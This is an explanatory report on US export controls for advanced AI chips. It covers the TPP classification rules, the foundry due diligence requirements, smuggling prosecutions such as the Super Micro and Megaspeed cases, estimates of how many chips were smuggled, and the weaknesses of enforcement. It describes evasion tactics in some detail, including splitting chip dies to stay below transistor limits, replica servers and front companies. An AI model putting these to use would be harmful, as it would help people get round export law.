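# Securing AI supply chains and research institutions against technology theft and foreign interference

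## What is being protected, and which rules apply?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. They originally covered weapons and "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military applications. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI), and it has rewritten the rules several times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the US rules.

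In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a military reason for the controls, arguing that advanced chips let China train AI models that improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. Critics doubt that the controls will work. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms, and another commenter thought the rules were too complex for many companies to know whether they were complying.

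### From a chip design to a trained model

A chip is only one form in which an AI capability can leave a country. For example, the American company Nvidia designs the H100, a data-centre processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with 80 billion transistors per chip, according to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a reseller's data sheet. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data. Server makers commonly mount four or eight of the finished chips in one machine, operators fill data centres with the machines, and developers buy or rent the computing to train models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. People at every step also have know-how that isn't listed in any inventory.

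| Step | What someone could take | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Circuit layouts and design files | A rival designer with access to an advanced chip factory |
| Fabrication | Production recipes, or chips ordered under a false name | A rival manufacturer, or a banned company posing as an ordinary customer |
| Packaging | High-bandwidth memory and assembly methods | A chip maker that has processors but lacks fast memory |
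| Server assembly | Complete servers | Any data-centre operator |
| Data centre | The installed chips, or hours of their time | Any developer able to pay |
| Training | Code, data, records of which experiments worked | A competing laboratory with chips of its own |
| Model weights | Files that contain the whole trained model | Anyone with enough servers to run it |
| Researchers' knowledge | Methods, judgement, unpublished results | A company, university or military body that hires, pays or pressures the person |

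A stolen circuit layout is useless without a factory that can make the chip, and few companies run such factories. To use a stolen server, a thief needs only a building, electricity and some technicians. Stolen model weights require even less, because the thief can rent servers to run them. A researcher's know-how, such as which experiments failed, can save a rival months of work, but only if the rival already has the chips to run the experiments that succeeded. Copying is also harder to notice than the theft of goods, because the original stays where it was.

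### Four routes of loss

The most tangible route is physical diversion, in which someone moves a chip to a buyer, place or use that its licence or the law does not allow. The buyer can then use the chip's computing power on its own premises for as long as the hardware lasts.

With rented access the chip never moves. A customer in China can log in to a data centre in a third country, train a model there and download the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledged that cloud computing had made this increasingly possible, and a rule of November 2026 now requires licences for some of it. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that US documents now use for AI, under an executive order.)

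Employees or hackers may steal or copy a company's designs, code or model weights without taking any hardware. Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities indirectly through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, without access to its weights.

The last route is through universities and research institutes, via joint projects, visiting researchers, foreign funding and recruitment programmes. It is the hardest to police because most of what is shared this way is ordinary science.

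A single scheme can involve both exfiltration and foreign interference. Exfiltration means taking protected data, designs or model weights out of an organisation without permission, as when a student copies a laboratory's confidential code for a foreign ministry. Foreign interference means covert, deceptive, corrupt or coercive action by a foreign state to influence an institution. A foreign official who secretly pays a professor to take up a topic, or threatens a student's family to make the student drop one, has interfered even if no data is taken.

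Lawful collaboration is different from either, and the partner's nationality alone does not determine whether the work is lawful. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that US export rules generally permit joint work even with nationals of countries of concern, provided that the results are of a kind researchers ordinarily publish and the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. This is difficult for governments because lawful work can transfer as much technology as theft does. A published training method, for example, is available to every military. Much of the dispute over research security is therefore about what the law should prohibit, and only part of it is about catching people who break the law.

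### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to determine whether the regulations cover an item, and then whether the transaction needs a licence. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything inside the United States, nearly every item of US origin wherever it is, and many foreign-made goods. Only some transactions involving these items need a licence, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

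To settle what an item is, BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each sensitive type of product has a five-character classification. The main one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. It rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

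TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic arithmetic of neural networks. Data sheets count it as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually equals the manufacturer's advertised speed. The bit length is the size of the largest number going into the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their scores add up.

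For the main version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. An asterisk matters here. The footnote in the data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that such figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its calculations, and that the speed without it is half as high. The US rule counts only the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations per second:

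989 × 16 = 15,824

The threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, and the H100's score is more than three times that. Overlooking the asterisk would double the score.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from avoiding the threshold by changing precision. Chips typically run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the score stays about the same. At 8 bits, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. At 64 bits, its best listed speed is 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 4,288, but the rule uses a chip's highest score.

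A second test catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip meets it if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of the logic silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. For a chip with a TPP of 1,600, that means a logic area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Other paragraphs of 3A090 cover a band of weaker data-centre chips and high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, fall outside the processor controls if their TPP is below 4,800.

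These calculations rely on an accurate data sheet, which a factory making chips for an unfamiliar customer may not have. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) therefore gave chip factories fixed tests to spot risky orders. A factory or packaging firm that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that 3A090 covers the chip. One way to overcome the presumption is to get a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Another is for the factory, or an approved packaging firm, to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so it could not qualify this way. BIS has since narrowed these options for designers in some countries.

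### Countries, companies and foreign-made goods

The controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, another law firm's guide, arranges by severity: Group A faces the least stringent controls, Group D contains countries that present foreign-policy concerns, and Group E contains those under comprehensive embargo. Within Group D, subgroup D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It follows the State Department's embargo list automatically, so a country can enter or leave D:5 before BIS amends its own text. The United Arab Emirates joined A:5, at the favourable end, in July 2026, though with a carve-out for advanced computing, as National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) reported.

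The licence requirement for advanced AI chips covers most of Group D and, since November 2026, five more countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the requirement also applies to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid it by taking delivery elsewhere.

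Some restrictions apply to named parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Entity List* names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals to which exports of specified items need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, generally decides who goes on the list. It can add a party without a conviction if it reasonably believes that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS can also list an address that several suspect companies share. Subsidiaries are a weak point. A rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but BIS suspended it, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of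 Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

The regulations also apply to goods after the first sale. Sending a covered item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and a change of user or use within one country is an "in-country transfer". Either can need a US licence, even if neither the seller nor the buyer has ever been to the United States. The law treats a shipment routed through a third country as an export to its final destination.

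The rules cover goods made abroad in two ways. The first applies to foreign products that contain controlled American parts, generally once those parts exceed 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent if it is bound for a Group E country. For some goods there is no minimum. The second, the foreign direct product rule, matters more for chips. It covers a foreign-made chip that meets the description in 3A090 if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on essential equipment that is such a product. Advanced chip making depends heavily on American design software and machinery, so an H100 shipped from Taiwan to China can need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States.

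### Knowledge and research

Export law also applies when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The release can be written or spoken, or it can involve letting someone inspect equipment in a way that reveals how it works. If an engineer in California explains controlled chip-production technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the documents to China.

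Storing technology on a foreign server is not an export if the owner protects it with strong end-to-end encryption and does not intentionally keep it in a D:5 country. Sharing the password requires the same authorisation as sharing the technology if the person sharing it knows this will release the technology to someone who needs a licence to receive it. Model weights no longer have their own classification. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created one, 4E091, for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The agency never enforced the rule that contained this classification, and rescinded the rule in November 2026.

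Most academic science falls outside these controls because of the fundamental research exclusion, which covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion is based on a 1985 policy in which the Reagan administration directed that the products of such research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, sets three conditions: the work must be fundamental research, the researchers must intend to publish it, and they must have accepted no restrictions on publication or on who may take part, including limits based on citizenship.

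Small differences in a contract can decide whether the exclusion applies. It still applies if a sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check it for confidential information that the sponsor supplied, but not if the sponsor can veto the findings. The exclusion also does not cover equipment, or controlled technology that an outsider lends to the project. For example, a professor who receives a company's controlled chip designs for a study can share the publishable results with the whole research group, but may need a licence before showing the designs to a doctoral student from China.

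## How do restricted AI chips reach China?

In the best-documented cases, smugglers bought chips through companies that looked like ordinary customers, then sent them to China. The largest US prosecution so far, *United States v. Liaw*, involves about $2.5 billion of servers. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the first indictment in March 2026 and an expanded one on 8 December 2026. Of the four people charged, one has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and two are fugitives, so no jury has heard the evidence yet.

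### How the servers moved

The servers came from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the scheme worked like this:

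1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers serving customers in China, told executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers from Super Micro. The indictment calls this buyer "Company-1".
2. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them from there to Company-1.
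4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes went to China, although nobody involved had a US licence to send them there.

The allegedly diverted servers contained H100, H200 and the newer, more powerful B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

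The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, not the value of those that reached China. The only specific figure prosecutors give for diverted goods is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025. For the rest, they say in the indictment that Company-1 had no capacity to use so many servers and that most of them went to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of total smuggling published by the research group Epoch AI, therefore assumes that the true value was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

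The indictment doesn't name Company-1 or the final customers. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) said Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of the customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

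### Replica servers

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1. The company brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024, and its rapid growth led Super Micro to audit it and pause shipments that October. The staff imposed another hold in April 2025 but soon lifted it. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove such holds. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

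In August 2025 Super Micro sent auditors to inspect the servers. The real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit. Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1.

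The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas in December 2025, when Commerce Department officials came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the replicas the day before. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach new ones, then repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Prosecutors say that Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

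Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee in 2025 cites a December 2024 report in the technology publication The Information about smugglers who copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers that had already gone to China and attached them to other equipment before inspections. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a sales record would not detect such a replica. Someone has to open the machine or switch it on.

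### Shao and Megaspeed

The December indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, and names Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reported prosecutors' allegations that Shao financed Nvidia-based servers that Megaspeed and its clients wanted, and organised the servers' delivery to China. The Department of Justice says that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, which is directly relevant to the military reason for the controls.

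Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different firms, as Epoch AI noted in April. The order described in the new charges went through a Japanese company. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through the Japanese company and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that some of these servers contained chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Prosecutors say Liaw was urging Shao in July to order another 256 servers quickly.

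Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 is the firmest evidence so far that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what anyone else did. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang and Shao remain at large.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export rules, and it has opened an internal inquiry. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and points out that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Its independent directors have begun their own investigation. The indictment partly supports Super Micro's defence, since prosecutors say its compliance team was among those deceived. But one of the accused sat on Super Micro's board, and Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer.

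### Other prosecutions

Smaller cases involved similar methods. The table combines EconoTimes' comparison of court records, Epoch AI's chip counts, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Entries for cases without a plea describe what prosecutors allege.

| Case | Route | Quantity | Paperwork or disguise | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | A US front company bought for customers in China | 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | The buyer posed as an estate agency but had never completed a property deal | Charges filed |
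| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | Through Malaysia or Singapore | About 1,600 H100s | Export papers named destinations that needed no licence | Charges filed |
| Hao Global (Houston) | Through a US warehouse to China | 1,776 H100s | Workers replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN" | Plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | From California through Thailand | Chips worth millions of dollars | The defendants tried to buy from a California hardware company | Charges filed; the scheme failed |

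EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases, including *Liaw*. The records include guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Singapore has arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

Most of these schemes depended on a buyer with a plausible reason to want the chips. A cloud company or data-centre operator can order thousands without attracting suspicion, but an estate agency's order for even 400 is harder to explain.

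South-East Asia was useful to smugglers because, at the time, exporters generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The first leg could therefore look lawful, and the offence lay in hiding the final recipient. The rule that BIS announced in November 2026 now requires licences for exports to those three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Japan is not on the list, so an order from a Japanese front company could still look routine.

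Smugglers relabel goods for the last part of the journey, when having a believable buyer no longer helps. Some sellers in China told journalists that they described their shipments as tea or toys. Each tactic is simple, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that governments underestimate evasion because they overlook how smugglers combine tactics. Once the chips are in China, they can be sold openly, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale of hardware under US export controls.

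### How many chips?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. The best-known figure, 140,000 chips in 2024, is the median of a model by Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. They extrapolated from known cases, mostly ones that journalists had uncovered. As Epoch AI explains the method, the model multiplies the number of vendors of banned chips in China by the number of chips that each vendor sells in a year. The plausible ranges were about 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are roughly 75 vendors and 1,560 chips:

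75 × 1,560 = 117,000

That is close to the published median. More of the uncertainty comes from the sales figures than from the number of vendors, since the highest sales figure is nearly 60 times the lowest, while the highest number of vendors is about four times the lowest.

Grunewald and Fist give a range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is hard to square with a range that starts at a tenth of that. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

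Even the low end would be a large increase. An earlier CNAS paper by the same authors (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or possibly a few thousand. Supply also appears to have been plentiful in 2024 because, according to press reports, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

Epoch AI's newer estimate of smuggled computing power covers the period up to the end of 2025. The median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In this unit, a B200 counts for more than an H100 and an A100 for less. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

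Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts from a list of chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for nearly nine tenths of these, so the total depends heavily on claims untested in court. The Megaspeed figure also comes from subtraction rather than shipping records. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Some of the missing 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. But Epoch AI wrote before the December charges and did not list Super Micro among Megaspeed's suppliers, so it may have missed servers that Megaspeed obtained through the Japanese company.

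The model then has to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10 per cent, there would be nine undetected chips for every detected one, compared with one for every four if it were 80 per cent.

The other method estimates sales inside China and gives a similar result, but it reuses the ranges from Grunewald and Fist. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on their work to produce a median estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

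Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, because smugglers have to hide the destination when goods leave Malaysia but have less reason to hide it when the goods arrive in China. Differences in how the two countries record trade could also explain some of the gap. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that was generally lawful during the period.

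### Nvidia's changing position

For years Nvidia maintained that its chips were not being diverted. As late as December 2025, it called reports of such smuggling "far-fetched", Gizmodo noted after the first *Liaw* indictment. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had expressed similar certainty.

Huang's position shifted when Congress questioned him in December 2026. Lawmakers were interested in Megaspeed partly because he had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who used to run the company. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and prosecutors have not charged her. In a written statement on 1 December, he told House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In his written statement to the Senate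 two days later, he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). At the Senate hearing he went further about smuggling in general, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Five days later, prosecutors published the charges that name Megaspeed.

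Huang has abandoned the general denial, and Sun's plea and the Hao Global deal contradict it. The narrower statement about Megaspeed is still in dispute, because the indictment is only an accusation and the company is not a defendant.

Nvidia's remaining defence is that it did not know about the diversion. The charges do not disprove this, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. However, Nvidia had seen enough to stop selling to Megaspeed 18 months before Huang testified. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives them little reason to investigate their customers beyond the legal minimum. An exporter that did only the minimum could truthfully say it had no evidence of diversion.

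A Republican senator has demanded Department of Commerce letters that might show what Nvidia had been told about Megaspeed, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has also delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export-control violations.

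## Who checks where AI chips go, and why do the checks fail?

The factory that makes an AI chip, the companies that sell it, and BIS share the job of tracking where it goes. They aim for traceability, which means knowing who holds a chip and where it is at each step after manufacture. In practice, they rely mostly on documents the buyer supplies, backed by some visits.

### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

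Diversion can begin before a chip is made. TSMC builds chips to other companies' designs, so it depends on its customers to explain what a chip does and who will use it. The Chinese technology company Huawei is on the Entity List and cannot order advanced chips directly, but it allegedly obtained more than 2 million of them from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That figure counts chips, not computing power, so it cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled Nvidia hardware.

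The affair became public in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. Press reports identified Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the suspected intermediary. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

BIS (2025) later explained why factories could miss such orders. Its guidance had told them to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the control thresholds. A customer could order a chip just under the transistor limit, then hire a separate packaging company to build it into a more powerful product. Some contracts prevented the factory from examining the customer's confidential design file. Even with the file, engineers can struggle to work out how fast the finished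 chip will run.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on the customer's word. Its new rule covers logic chips made with a "16/14 nanometre" process or a more advanced one, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. Phone processors and many other harmless products also use these processes, so a factory or packaging company has three ways to overcome the presumption that such a chip is a data-centre processor under 3A090:

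- The designer has a status that BIS trusts. BIS named 33 "approved" designers at the outset, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorised" if they had no Chinese parent and gave the factory information to pass on to BIS. The rule set a cut-off of 13 April 2026, after which a designer also had to apply for approval and would keep authorised status for only 180 days.
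- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose these tests because the companies involved can verify them. A factory knows which process it used. To estimate the transistor count, it multiplies the area of each die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. A designer can't lower the estimate by leaving part of a die empty, because the calculation is based on how many transistors could fit.

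Suppose a start-up designs an AI chip for a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. Each die measures 250 square millimetres and performs 160 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. The start-up wants two dies in each package:

90 million × 250 × 2 = 45 billion transistors

160 × 16 × 2 = 5,120 TPP

The score is above the 4,800 threshold, so this is a controlled chip. Under the old guidance, the factory would have had no warning, because the chip's 45 billion transistors are below the 50 billion threshold. Under the 2025 rule, the factory can't attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so the chip is presumed to be controlled unless its designer has approved or authorised status.

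If the start-up packages each die separately, the transistor count falls to 22.5 billion, and the factory can truthfully give the attestation. But the single die still has a TPP of 2,560 and a performance density of 2,560 ÷ 250, or about 10.2, which is enough to meet the second test in 3A090. Overcoming the presumption does not change whether the chip meets that test, so an honest designer would declare it and the controls would still apply. But a designer could understate the chip's speed, and nobody could detect this from the transistor count. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a product below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but it is possible, and the buyer could then install the small chips in large numbers.

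### What changed in November 2026

The rule of November 2026 stopped many designers from relying on the transistor count. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, says that an attestation from the factory or the packaging company is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The newspaper says the rule targets Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit, much as the start-up described above did.

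The start-up's position therefore depends on its headquarters:

| Headquarters | One die (22.5 billion transistors) | Two dies (45 billion transistors) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, with a recent application to BIS | The factory can rely on the designer's authorised status | The same |
| Malaysia | An attestation was enough until November 2026; the designer now needs BIS approval | The designer needs BIS approval |
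| China | An attestation was enough until November 2026; the factory must now treat the chip as controlled | The factory must treat the chip as controlled |

A Chinese designer cannot apply for approval. BIS excludes companies based in arms-embargoed countries because they could come under heavy pressure to give factories false information.

TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that the company had halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. It will generally limit these customers to older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. If so, the 2025 version of the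 rule had left a substantial route open, although Reuters could not verify how those orders were arranged. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations.

### Checks on the buyer

Once a chip leaves the factory, the seller becomes responsible for checking the customer. The seller first compares the names of everyone in the transaction with the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties and looks up who owns them. These checks can stop a listed company that orders in its own name, or a subsidiary whose Chinese parent appears in a company register, but they cannot identify a new front company with a clean record and a hidden backer. Super Micro's staff blocked Megaspeed, but prosecutors say the order was then placed again through a Japanese company.

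A seller that discovers a customer belongs to a listed company can still have no automatic duty to treat that customer as listed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has twice suspended its rule on listed companies' subsidiaries. This gap is narrower for advanced AI chips because the licence requirement already covers any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. According to the bureau, the November 2026 rule also requires chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in China and other arms-embargoed countries. TSMC now asks about customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, even when the order comes from Europe or the United States.

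The seller may then ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the chips, where and for what. A careful seller can compare this with the buyer's floor space, electricity supply and existing customers, and may find the order is far too large. But the buyer can falsify the supporting papers too, as Company-1 allegedly did with its data-centre leases. Prosecutors can later use a false statement as evidence of intent, but it can also protect a seller who avoided finding out whether it was true.

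### Records and warning signs

Serial numbers link a server to a sale, and shipping papers show where the carrier delivered it. With both, an investigator who finds a server in China can trace it to the first buyer. An auditor can also visit the buyer to check that the machines are still there. But neither record shows whether a server was later moved, and the replica servers in the *Liaw* case allegedly carried labels that let them pass as the real ones. Under the 2025 rule, factories that make controlled chips for authorised designers must also send BIS quarterly reports listing the designer, the products and the quantity sold. BIS can use these to spot an unknown company that suddenly starts buying many advanced chips, but not to track the chips afterwards.

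BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that a sale may be illegal. The vetting form for authorised designers, for example, includes questions about whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding firm and whether anyone appears to be paying too much. A seller that sees a red flag has to investigate and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

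Red flags do little against a buyer with a plausible reason to want the chips, and smugglers can also read the published list. Numerical flags are especially easy to avoid. Once BIS had announced that it was worried about products with more than 50 billion transistors, a designer could aim for 49 billion.

### Visits after delivery

An end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer after delivery, is the only one of these methods that sends a government employee to see the hardware. It can reveal an empty building, a site without enough power, or a company that does not exist at its stated address. But if officials give notice, the buyer has time to prepare. The check also shows only where the servers are on the day of the visit. The buyer can move them afterward, or rent time on them to a Chinese customer without moving them.

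US officials also need the host country's cooperation. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Singapore's prime minister had offered to facilitate US checks on the use of AI chips. The new rule puts pressure on less willing governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

### A small agency with larger penalties

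BIS has a small budget for this work. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of the agency's emergency funding. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, put that at 10.5 per cent of the agency's total budget, which implies about $190 million for all its work that year, including licensing. The servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 were worth roughly 13 times that budget. Six Democratic senators called the freeze illegal and warned that it would damage enforcement.

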